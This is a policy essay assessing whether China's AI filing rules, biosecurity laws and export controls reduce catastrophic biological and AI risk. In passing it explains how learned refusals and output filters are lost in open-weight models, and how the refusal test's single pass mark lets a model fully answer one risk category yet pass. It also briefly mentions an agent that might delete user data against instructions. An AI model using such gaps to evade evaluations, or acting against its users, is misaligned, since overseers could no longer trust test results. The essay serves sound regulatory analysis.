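# Does China's security-driven regulation reduce catastrophic biological and AI risk?

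## The rules, the risks and the two views

China regulates recommendation algorithms, generative artificial intelligence (AI) and human genetic material through many laws, ministerial rules and export controls. The oldest, from 1998, cover human tissue and blood samples, and most of the AI rules date from 2022 or later. Observers disagree about whether these measures reduce the risk of a catastrophe such as a man-made pandemic or an AI-enabled attack. Some think they exist to protect Communist Party rule and national control of data, and do little to prevent such catastrophes. Others think they make dangerous tools harder to obtain, whatever their purpose.

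Catastrophic risk here means the chance of mass-casualty harm from engineered or escaped pathogens, AI-enabled attacks, or AI systems that escape human control. Regime security means protecting Party rule and political stability. It is distinct from public safety, but the two can overlap. A virus that leaks from a laboratory endangers both the public and the government's standing, while a satirical video about a leader endangers, at most, the regime. When officials make a rule for regime security or trade advantage, any resulting rise or fall in catastrophic risk is the rule's incidental effect.

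### Pathogens, samples and model weights

Gain-of-function work is research that gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as easier transmission. Researchers can do it by editing genes or by serial passage, which means growing a microbe in one host or culture after another so that it adapts. Both methods appear in a proposed Chinese export ban, summarised in the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. In gene synthesis screening, these companies check the sequence and the customer before shipping.

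Chinese law places human genetic resources and pathogens under the same heading of biological security but regulates them separately. Human genetic resources comprise organs, tissues and cells that contain human genetic material, together with the data derived from them, according to Mondaq's *我国生物安全及人类遗传资源监管合规要点综述（2026版）* (2026), a compliance survey for drug companies. Examples include a hospital patient's blood sample and the sequence file that a laboratory makes from it. A cultured influenza virus falls under the rules on pathogen laboratories. Strict control of human samples is therefore weak evidence of strict control of pathogens.

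On the AI side, much depends on open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. When a developer publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can download the model, run it privately and alter it, including for cyber attacks, as the Stanford researcher Graham Webster points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He notes that the most capable models may need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. Publishing the weights alone does not make a model open source, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) observes that Chinese developers who publish weights usually keep their training data and training code private. The difference between an open-weight model and an online service matters greatly to a regulator, because a company can change or withdraw a service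 but cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### Who regulates what

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) started as a manager of internet content. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a history for the Carnegie Endowment, describes it as marginal to AI policy before 2020 and dominant from 2020 to late 2022, a period in which it wrote rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Companies that offer AI services to the public must file with the CAC, a process that combines registration with a security assessment. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers export controls and, with the Ministry of Science and Technology, issues the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export (the export catalogue). The science ministry led the national AI plan of 2017 and ran the genetic-resources system until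 1 May 2024, when a State Council order transferred that job to the National Health Commission (China Briefing, *Navigating China's Evolving Approach to Human Genetic Resources*). The science ministry kept a smaller role, and in May 2026 it issued ethical guidelines for research on human genetic data (Xinhua, *China issues ethical guidelines to regulate human genetic data research*). The health commission now approves exports of human samples and international research that uses them, and since January 2025 it has also reviewed the construction of high-level pathogen laboratories.

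This division is awkward for AI models that can advise on pathogens. The CAC regulates such a model when it is offered as a public service, and MOFCOM may regulate it when it is exported. The health commission's laboratory rules apply only when someone uses the advice in a laboratory.

The texts also differ in legal force. The national legislature passes laws, the State Council (China's cabinet) issues regulations, and ministries issue more detailed rules. All of these are binding, but guidance is not.

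| Date | Instrument | Subject | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Interim measures on human genetic resources | Early national controls on collecting and exporting human samples | No longer in force; the 2019 regulation took their place |
| 2001 onwards | Export catalogue | Technologies that exporters may not transfer abroad, or may transfer only under licence | In force, with amendments up to July 2025 |
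| July 2019 | Regulation on human genetic resources | Collection, storage, use and export of samples and data | In force; revised in 2024 |
| April 2021 | Biosecurity Law | Framework for epidemics, laboratories, genetic resources and bioterrorism | In force; amended in April 2024 |
| March 2022 | Rules on recommendation algorithms | Content duties, user controls and an algorithm registry | In force |
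| January 2023 | Rules on deep synthesis | Labels and identity checks for AI-generated media | In force |
| July 2023 (publication) | Interim measures on generative AI | Duties of public generative AI services | In force |
| July 2023 | Implementing rules on human genetic resources | Procedures for approvals, filings and inspections | In force; revised version since 11 November 2026 |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework | AI risks and suggested responses | Guidance; revised in September 2025 |
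| December 2024 (latest revision) | Regulation on pathogen laboratories | Classes of pathogen and grades of laboratory | In force |
| October 2026 | Additions to the export catalogue | 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power | Draft; interim registration duty in force |

Two of these entries changed late in 2026. The science ministry released the first implementing rules on genetic resources in June 2023 (Gu, You and colleagues, 2023), and the health commission's revision took effect on the day it was published (Li, *新修订《人类遗传资源管理条例实施细则》公布*, 2026). MOFCOM invited comments on the export additions until 15 November, but required exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies at once (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, or Announcement No. 48, 2026). On 3 December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the additions as a proposal, in *China Proposes Expanded Export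 Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

### One word for safety and security

Mandarin generally uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and malfunctions, and "security" for protection against adversaries. "National security" extends to the survival of the state. In biology, biosafety means keeping microbes inside the laboratory, and biosecurity means keeping them from people who would misuse them. The Chinese term *shengwu anquan* covers both. The name of the 2021 statute is usually translated as "Biosecurity Law", but it appears as "Biosafety Law" in a machine translation of the National Health Commission's guide to export licences.

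The statute's definition does not settle which English word is better. As Mondaq reproduces it, the definition covers defence against dangerous biological agents, the steady development of biotechnology, the health of people and ecosystems, and the capacity to maintain national security. A laboratory leak, a terrorist's pathogen culture and a foreign company's collection of Chinese blood samples can all be "biosecurity" problems under it.

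AI texts raise the same difficulty. In October 2026, a MOFCOM spokesperson defended the draft export controls by saying they aimed to keep AI *anquan kekong* (安全可控), according to the Chinese text in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* translates this as "safe and controllable". Webster translated similar language in a July 2026 speech by Xi Jinping as "security and controllability". Neither is a mistranslation, but the first suggests concern that an AI system might go wrong, while the second suggests concern about preserving the state's control.

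A sympathetic reader can therefore mistake a sentence about guarding the state for one about AI safety, and a sceptic can dismiss a sentence about public danger as talk of Party control. The harms named in a text are a better guide to its meaning than the noun. The MOFCOM spokesperson spoke of malicious code in the hands of non-state actors and of AI remaining under human control, and both concern catastrophic risk however the noun is translated. The CAC's definition of "important data" is harder to classify. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), it covers information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, so a restriction on such data could serve any of the four.

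### The two views

Critics who argue that the rules aim at political control, and so miss the dangerous cases, point first to who wrote the rules and what they contain. The 2022 algorithm rules required platforms to promote "positive energy" and socialist values, and Singer and Sheehan conclude that regulators in those years were building controls on information flows rather than addressing the safety questions being discussed in the West. They also find that strictness followed the leadership's technological confidence and the state of the economy. The CAC issued a severe draft of its generative AI rules in April 2023, then a much softer version in July after scholars and companies objected during a slump. In biology, CGTN's *China issues guidelines on genetic resource management* (2019) reported that a vice-minister introduced the 2019 regulation by calling genetic resources "strategic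 resources". Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity* (2026) set the 2026 revision beside a smuggling case involving more than 100,000 blood samples from pregnant women, presenting foreign access to Chinese samples as the threat. ChinaTalk reads recent versions of the export catalogue as a set of dependencies that Beijing can use against other countries. Critics infer that a system designed to catch forbidden speech, foreign collectors and lost trade advantage will let through a politically harmless question about a virus, or a risky experiment in a Chinese laboratory that has the required paperwork. They are inferring results from aims, and Singer and Sheehan's history supports the claim about aims much better than the claim about results.

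The opposing case is that an attacker needs a capable model, materials and time to work unnoticed. Permits and identity checks can stop some attackers and leave a trail behind others, even if the official who designed them was thinking about dissidents. Webster says that going online in China involves several layers of identity verification and surveillance, so an organised attempt by dissidents to get round the controls would probably be traceable. Someone planning a biological attack would leave the same trail. He adds that China's generative AI rules cover every stage from training data to the finished service, including those at which developers can remove hazardous biological knowledge or train a model to refuse. On this view, Beijing already has controls that it could use against biological misuse. Some Chinese commentators go further and say that controls are intended to reduce such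 risks. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at an industry portal, called the AI export listings a measure against proliferation in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The argument does not depend on that claim. It is more vulnerable to displacement, in which a blocked user switches to another route, such as a downloaded model or a foreign supplier.

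### Purpose, effect and the missing comparison

Public discussion often confuses the purpose of regulation with its effect. Introducing a 2024 interview on Chinese AI, the 80,000 Hours podcast asked whether the country's regulation signals "a real commitment to safety or just more information control". A complete answer would explain what officials want, but not whether a catastrophe has become less likely. Drafting history, official statements and statutory aims are evidence of purpose. For instance, Article 1 of the State Council's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on the Administration of Human Genetic Resources* (2024) lists the regulation's aims as the protection and reasonable use of those resources, public health, national security and the public interest. This establishes what the drafters declared, but not that requiring approval has ever stopped anyone dangerous.

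An effect is a difference between two situations:

*Effect on risk = P(catastrophe with the rules) − P(catastrophe without them, for the same firms and laboratories)*

P is the probability over some fixed period, and a negative result means that the rules reduce risk. "Without them" describes a situation in which criminal law and each company's own reasons for caution would remain. Nobody can observe the second term, and catastrophes are too rare to measure the first directly, so researchers use proxies.

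Comparing China with the United States does not isolate the effect of regulation, because the two countries' firms differ as well as their rules. Webster cites a Silicon Valley consensus that the leading open Chinese models trail the American ones by roughly six months, so a Chinese model that gives a would-be attacker poor help may simply be less capable. Comparing China before and after a rule is also difficult, because the models of 2026 are far more capable than those the CAC had in mind in 2022. Company decisions can be misleading evidence too. In 2026 Alibaba withheld the weights of the strongest version of its Qwen 3.6 series and sold access to it as an online service, though it resumed publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8. Webster thinks Alibaba most likely withheld the weights for business reasons. If he is right, the decision is not evidence that regulation worked.

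The refusal rate, meaning the share of test requests that a model declines to answer, has a similar weakness. A high rate is evidence for the filing system only if the same developer would have released a less cautious model without the system. Even then, the benefit depends on whether users can remove the refusals or switch to a less cautious model.

The rules' effects inside China and abroad need separate estimates. The filing requirement applies to AI services offered to the Chinese public, but a foreign user may run the same company's published model weights without any filing. The proposed ban on exporting gain-of-function techniques would limit what foreign laboratories can obtain, while leaving Chinese laboratories under domestic rules. Because a pathogen can cross borders, restricting access only in China or only abroad may do little to protect people in either place.

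## How controls made for political ends could lower risk, and why they might not

A control on AI or biology prevents an attack only if the attacker uses the route it covers, fails to get through, and does not then find another way. A simple formula combines these conditions:

*Harm averted = share of misuse attempts using the controlled route × share of those blocked × share of those blocked who do not switch route*

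Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people worldwide try to use AI to help make a biological weapon, and 20 of them use a Chinese service that has filed with the CAC. The service blocks 16 of the 20 (80%), and half of those 16 switch to something else, such as a downloaded model. The other 8 give up, so the control averts 8 of the 100 attempts. The table changes one number at a time.

| Invented case | On the controlled route | Blocked | Do not switch | Averted |
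|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 80% | 50% | 8 |
| Perfect blocking | 20 | 100% | 50% | 10 |
| No switching | 20 | 80% | 100% | 16 |
| Wider coverage | 60 | 80% | 50% | 24 |

Perfect blocking would stop only two more attackers, because 80 never used the service. In this example, expanding coverage could therefore stop more attackers than improving the filter. The formula does not include the rule's purpose, so a control designed for political censorship could in principle stop a terrorist.

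The formula treats all attempts as equal. The most skilled attackers are probably the most dangerous and the best at switching to another model, so averting 8% of attempts may avert much less than 8% of the harm. But switching takes time, and an attacker who ends up with a worse model may fail. The formula also leaves out accidents and any new risk the rules create.

### From the model to the laboratory

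The earliest opportunity to stop misuse comes before a model is released. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) traces the filing duty to Article 17 of the 2023 interim measures, which covers services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The assessment lets a regulator hold back a model, or demand changes, while the only copy is still on the company's servers. It also forces the developer to employ people who test models and keep records. If those testers find that a model will explain how to enhance a virus, the developer can train it to refuse. But they will find this only if they test for it, and the required tests concentrate on political and social harms.

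Every query to a model on a company's servers passes through software the company controls, so the company can log it and flag suspicious patterns, according to *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), a policy paper on biological risk. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAI has used such monitoring to stop scams, influence operations and malware campaigns. In China, identity checks would tie a flagged account to a named person. Knowing this may deter some people from asking dangerous questions, though logs would not show that benefit.

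Tracing still depends on someone following up the leads. In January 2026, police and the FBI raided a house in Las Vegas and found laboratory equipment and bottles of unknown liquid. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* connects the house to an illegal laboratory discovered three years earlier in Reedley, California, where investigators found thousands of vials, some possibly containing dangerous pathogens. The authorities had known of a possible Las Vegas connection since 2023, but they raided the house only after a separate tip.

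Developers can filter a model's answers or its training data. An output filter is a separate program that checks an answer before the user sees it, so it is lost when someone runs the weights privately. Refusals learned in training stay in the weights, but users can remove them with little technical effort. Leaving hazardous text out of the training data should be more durable, because the model never learns the material. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an essay on biological misuse, calls this approach promising but notes that researchers have tried it only at fairly small scale. A determined user could also restore some of the missing knowledge by training the finished model on specialist data.

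Chinese developers already have to document that their training data complies with official requirements. Finding and deleting text about hazardous biology is much the same work as removing forbidden political text, so a company could filter out both. Until it does, a filter designed to find political material will leave virology papers in the training data.

Biological controls act later, when an attacker needs an organism or a laboratory technique. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and motivation when it tried to weaponise anthrax in 1993, but it used the wrong bacterial strain and its liquid contained too few spores. Permits for samples and techniques can preserve such obstacles. They reduce how many people hold dangerous material and create a record of who does.

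Some of China's rules are meant to reduce biological risk. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) lists a 2001 criminal-law amendment against illegally making, trading, moving, storing or releasing infectious pathogens, and export controls since 2002 on biological agents, equipment and technology with both civilian and military uses. Any reduction in risk from these measures should not count as a side effect of the controls on human genetic resources, which do not cover pathogens and probably reduce risk much less.

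Restrictions on data might matter more as AI tools for biology improve. Goldsmith warns in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that a group could combine freely available model designs and biological data to develop an airborne pathogen. He adds that specialised biological design tools do not yet seem able to produce pathogens that are dangerous at scale. Chinese data controls would slow such a group only if they covered data useful for designing pathogens and nobody had published equivalent data elsewhere.

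### Turning the apparatus towards new dangers

A government that already registers models and inspects companies can start regulating a new danger faster than one that must first create a regulator. In early 2026, Chinese technology companies and local governments rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that performs tasks on a user's computer. Central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security concerns. China's national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or production data. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a small, real case of an AI system departing from its user's intentions. The response was fast, but the restrictions they describe applied to state bodies, and the harm was far from catastrophic.

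Their main proposal is to use the filing system to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits to test its models for dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds, and says what it will do if a model crosses one. For example, a developer might promise to keep a model's weights private if tests show that the model substantially helps novices make a pathogen. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

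Under a recommended national standard from 2025, a provider documents its training data, data labelling and monitoring plans, then tests the model against 31 listed risks. Zhang and colleagues would add a safety policy to the documents and catastrophic-risk tests to the assessment. They suggest using the test suite already developed by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute. The regulator could let companies choose their own thresholds, as California does, or prescribe what they must do at each level.

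The proposal looks feasible because regulators who can make a company test for 31 risks can make it test for more. There is also a precedent in a February 2024 official draft of the same requirements, which told developers to pay attention to AI systems that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons.

There is also a good case for compelling developers to act, because their voluntary promises have produced little. Three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, agreed at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish safety frameworks, and none had done so when Zhang and colleagues wrote. They cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills without publishing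 the results.

It is less certain whether the requirement would reduce risk. Developers would still run many of the tests themselves, and Zhang and colleagues concede that this makes opacity and underreporting more likely. A company could also set its thresholds so high that no model reaches them, and the regulator would need its own biologists or independent evaluators to notice this.

Commercial pressure is another difficulty. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, in which one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals carry on. A Chinese regulator could partly solve this problem by imposing the same limits on every domestic developer, but it could not bind American ones.

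The proposal asks providers to keep a safety policy with their other filing documents, whereas California requires large developers to publish theirs. Outside researchers could not check a policy that only the CAC can read. A rule that applied only when a company launched a public service could also miss a dangerous model used inside the company, or one whose weights the company posted online. To cover open-weight models, the rule would also have to make publication of the weights depend on the test results.

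### Where the argument could fail

Critics object that China's rules screen for the wrong content, and the literature mostly supports them. Zhang and colleagues write that current measures mainly address harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophic risks. They also cite an Asia Society analysis in which control of information tops the government's implicit ranking of AI risks. If a service has no filter for questions about growing a virus, the share blocked in the formula is close to zero, however strict the service is about politics.

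Defenders can reply that a company that already has classifiers, testers and logs can add a category of forbidden biological help at modest cost. Government-affiliated researchers also test for risks other than political content. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology assessed fifteen code-writing models, partly on how often they enabled non-professionals to produce complete attack code, and rated two as high risk. Chinese companies could therefore plausibly block dangerous biology, but this is not evidence that they do.

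A more damaging objection is that misuse can shift to copies of models that the filing rules do not cover. The rules do not reach people abroad who run Chinese open-weight models themselves, and users in China can also switch from the filed service to a downloaded copy. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* describes a contradiction between China's censorship at home and its position as the leading distributor of models that escape censorship. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says that Kimi K3, a recent model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has published weights and a low cost but lacks guardrails.

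Even if China restricted its models, people could still get capable ones from other countries. The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, has likewise said that if other capable countries do not restrict model weights, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. Developers' practices vary widely, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight AI, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

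The best reply is that displacement is rarely complete and the alternatives may be worse. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* maintains that the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. If so, safeguards applied in China before release would reach users everywhere, and an attacker avoiding them would have to accept a weaker model, at least for a time, or use an older copy already in circulation. Beijing also has room to act, since Webster stresses that Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech both called for control and encouraged open source. But the safeguards would have to keep working after a model is downloaded, and safeguards of that kind are currently the least developed.

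Compliance may also take staff and computing power away from more useful safety work. A team checking a model against a list of political topics has less time to test whether the model can help someone culture anthrax. The scarcity of published risk evaluations is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with commercial secrecy or lack of interest. Eight of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments had failed to publish a framework, including companies outside China that do not face the same content rules. On the other hand, compliance may leave a company with testing staff it would not otherwise have hired. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how Chinese developers divide their safety budgets and whether that changed after 2023.

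Unlike the other problems, secrecy could make the rules harmful overall. Officials who treat bad news as a threat to stability have a reason to hold it back, and so do companies that depend on their approval. Delay is especially dangerous in an epidemic. If infections doubled every three days, which is again an invented figure, sixteen times as many people would be infected after a twelve-day delay. A few such delays could outweigh many small gains from filtering and permits, so China's record in real outbreaks is an important test.

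Confidential reporting can reduce this danger. China's 2025 emergency guidelines for generative AI sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automated monitoring of user inputs and model outputs. Zhang and colleagues also suggest dedicated channels to the authorities and investigations that look for causes without assigning blame. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and Chinese regulators could adopt the same principle. Even so, quick reports to the Chinese government protect other countries only if it shares them.

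### The state's own programmes

The remaining objection is that rules for companies and researchers do little to restrain the state. The U.S. State Department (2025) said in its annual review of arms-control compliance that Chinese military medical institutions conducted toxin and biotechnology research with potential weapons applications in 2024. It said this raised concerns about compliance with Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The department also assesses that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, but says it lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated that programme, as Article II requires.

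Members of the convention submit annual declarations meant to build confidence. The Chinese and US governments both say that China has submitted one every year since 1989, but they dispute the contents. According to the State Department, the declarations have never disclosed the old programme or two suspected production sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, and they omit current research on marine toxins. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the US government first raised the marine-toxin work publicly in April 2024. A US official told the newspaper that China had postponed regular bilateral talks on chemical and biological weapons since 2020.

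China rejects the accusations. In 2024 its embassy spokesman in Washington, Liu Pengyu, dismissed the findings as "false narratives". In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on April 25, 2025* (2025), Guo called the 2025 report "groundless vilification" and insisted that China earnestly fulfils its obligations. He did not discuss the toxin research. An arms-control white paper of November 2025, posted by the ministry, says that China fully complies with the convention and supports a binding protocol with effective verification.

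The American findings justify concern, but they do not establish that China has a weapons programme today. The State Department judged Russia and North Korea to be in violation of the convention but used weaker language about China. Its public report gives little of the evidence behind its conclusions, some of which may be classified. Officials can also make claims that their own reports do not contain. In 2020 the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that a US envoy's claim about Russia exploiting nuclear verification rules did not appear in that year's compliance report. Toxin research can serve medicine and defence as well as weapons, and Goldsmith notes that the convention has no verification system that would let outsiders determine its purpose.

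Chinese law formally applies to the state too. The 2021 Biosecurity Law prohibits developing, making, acquiring, storing, possessing or using biological weapons, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, and the defence ministry belongs to the group of agencies that coordinates compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. But the government, which is itself under suspicion, would have to enforce the ban on itself.

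Defenders of the rules can answer that private misuse is a separate danger, and that a government with a secret weapons programme would still want to keep pathogens away from terrorists. Goldsmith makes a similar argument about AI: no state benefits from the uncontrolled spread of models that can help to design pathogens, whatever weapons it pursues itself. This is a good reason to estimate the two risks separately, but the risk from a state laboratory remains, because a pathogen could leak or an insider could steal one. The filing system wouldn't keep AI out of such a laboratory either. The State Department judges that China is probably able to use publicly available AI tools for weapons-related biology, and the system covers only services offered to the public, not a model that a military institute downloads and runs for its own staff.

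## What the binding AI rules require

Article 2 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) limits the filing system to public services. The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. A drug company can therefore run a model for its own chemists without filing, and a laboratory can train one on viral genomes without filing. The measures also don't cover a Hangzhou company that sells a chatbot only in Brazil.

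Article 17 requires public services to file if they have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", but the measures do not define that phrase. Read literally, it could cover a popular chatbot that is weak at biology and exclude a protein-design tool with a few hundred specialist users, even if the tool would be more useful to someone designing a toxin. Regulators seem to read the phrase broadly. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and censorship, says companies must file any model they want to launch legally in China.

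### How the rules overlap

A chatbot company has to comply with several sets of rules at once. The 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms cover services that generate, rank, filter or personalise online information, according to the law firm Han Kun's guide, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). They introduced the algorithm filing that the 2023 measures reuse. They also require companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations, and forbid unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits. The deep-synthesis provisions of January 2023 extended filing to services that generate text, speech, music, images or virtual people, and to the companies that supply the underlying technology, even if another company runs the public-facing app. The 2023 measures apply the deep-synthesis labelling rules to generated images and video, which may help viewers recognise fake videos but does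 not make a laboratory protocol less useful to an attacker.

The Cybersecurity Law ranks above these ministerial rules. Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 added its first article on AI, as Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) reported. Article 20 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) commits the state to supporting AI research, building computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring, but gives developers no specific duty. The amendments probably affect companies more by raising fines and extending the law to more conduct abroad, both of which the Library of Congress' *China* (2026) also lists.

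Some of the law's general provisions are relevant to dangerous uses of AI. Article 29 forbids supplying programs or tools made specifically for breaking into networks or stealing data. Article 48 forbids websites and chat groups set up to teach criminal methods or to make prohibited items. Both could apply to someone who uses a chatbot to write an attack program or a pathogen recipe and then distributes it. They fit the chatbot's developer less well, since a general-purpose model is not made specifically for crime.

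The newest rules cover human-like AI services and took effect on 15 July 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the CAC issued them with four other bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security. In City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), Article 2 covers services that imitate a person's character, thinking and manner of communication in continuing emotional interaction with the public in mainland China. It excludes customer service, work assistants, teaching and scientific research without such interaction. The rules therefore cover a virtual companion but not an assistant that helps a biologist plan experiments.

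Providers must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, intervene when someone shows signs of suicide, and refuse to offer minors a virtual partner or relative. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) identifies the central risk as "anthropomorphic inducement", the harm a machine can do by behaving like a person. Article 8 also bans content that promotes terrorism or incites crime, but the required safety assessment concentrates on training data, users in crisis, children, older people and complaints.

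Ethics-review measures from spring 2026 may cover some research that the generative AI measures exempt. According to Latham & Watkins, organisations whose AI activities may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review the work, and certain high-risk activities that affect human behaviour, emotions or health also need expert review. An ethics committee could ask whether a biological model might help someone make a weapon, but those high-risk categories do not prompt it to do so.

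### One chatbot, from training data to launch

A company building a general chatbot for the Chinese public would work from a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. A company that wants to launch has little choice but to follow it, although the standard is formally a recommendation and its detailed test methods appear in an appendix marked "for reference". Its introduction says that it supports filing, and China Media Project describes meeting the CAC's standards as a condition of filing.

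Before collecting data from a website or supplier, the engineers check a random sample, and they must reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy information". They check again after collection and then filter all the data with keywords, classification models and manual checks. The company must also record where the data came from and obtain consent for personal information. People who label data for safety training must receive instruction and take an examination, and someone else must review each label.

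During training, the company must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of its main measures of quality. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated weekly, and three banks of test questions. The first has at least 2,000 questions for testing what the model generates, the second has at least 500 that the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 that it should answer. The company must update the first two at least monthly. It writes the questions itself, so an unimaginative or careless developer will get an easy test.

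Before the standard, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document that describes the assessment report. The company may do its own assessment of the model or hire an outside assessor. For each requirement, the report records, with supporting evidence, whether the service meets it, fails it or is not covered by it. If the company did the assessment, at least three people sign the report: the company's legal representative and the heads of the safety and legal assessments. The report can conclude that a service only partly meets the requirements if it explains the failures. The document does not specify how many failures the regulator will accept.

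The company submits the report when it files with the CAC. TC260's document required a company building on another firm's model to use one already filed, a condition the 2025 standard does not repeat. Once the filing is complete, the company can launch. It must publish a description of the service and its limits, label generated images and video, provide a complaints channel and employ monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service.

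Supervision continues after launch. Under Article 14 of the 2023 measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. If it discovers a user breaking the law through the service, it must act against the account, keep the records and report the violation. Inspectors can ask about the sources of the training data, the labelling rules and how the algorithm works. The provider must reassess the model after an important update.

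If the company later gives the chatbot a personality and sells it as a companion, the July 2026 rules apply as well. To launch the feature, the company must do another safety assessment and this time submit a report to the provincial branch of the CAC. It must also do an assessment when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check the assessment and filing before they list the app. These checks make it difficult to run a large unregistered service in China.

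### The tests and their pass marks

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, separatism, the promotion of terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, matter mainly for services in fields such as medicine and finance. The list supports the view of legal and media scholars Zou and Zhang that the 2023 measures focus particularly on information content.

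The standard's tests have several pass marks, but press coverage has reduced them to two. 24.kg, a Kyrgyz news site relaying The Wall Street Journal, reported that 96% of training data must be safe and that chatbots must refuse 95% of prompts likely to produce unwanted answers. Both figures are in the standard, but they apply to samples of the data and prompts.

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed at that minimum |
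|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type of data | 98% acceptable | 2% of the sample |
| Generated answers | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable in each | 100 in each |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

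The 95% mark applies to a bank of at least 500 questions, from which the tester draws at least 300 at random. A tester who uses all 500 can accept up to 25 failures. The bank must include at least 20 questions on each of the 17 risks in the political and discrimination groups. In a 500-question bank, these minimums account for 340 questions, and the company chooses how to distribute the other 160.

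A model can answer every question about one risk and still pass the refusal test. For example, a bank might have exactly 500 questions, 20 of them about terrorism, and a model might answer all 20 but refuse the other 480. If the tester uses the whole bank, the model passes with a refusal rate of 96%. If the tester draws 300 questions at random, about 12 will be about terrorism on average, and the model fails only if the draw includes 16 or more, which happens about 5% of the time. The standard could prevent this by setting a pass mark for each risk, but it sets only an overall one.

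The test of generated answers is looser still. A model may fail 100 of the 1,000 sampled questions, and a risk with the minimum of 50 questions in the bank can account for at most 50 of those failures. A model could therefore fail every question on two such risks and still pass. This tolerance makes some sense for defamation or crude stereotypes, where assessors will disagree and one bad answer does limited harm, but much less for pathogens, where one complete and correct answer may be all an attacker needs.

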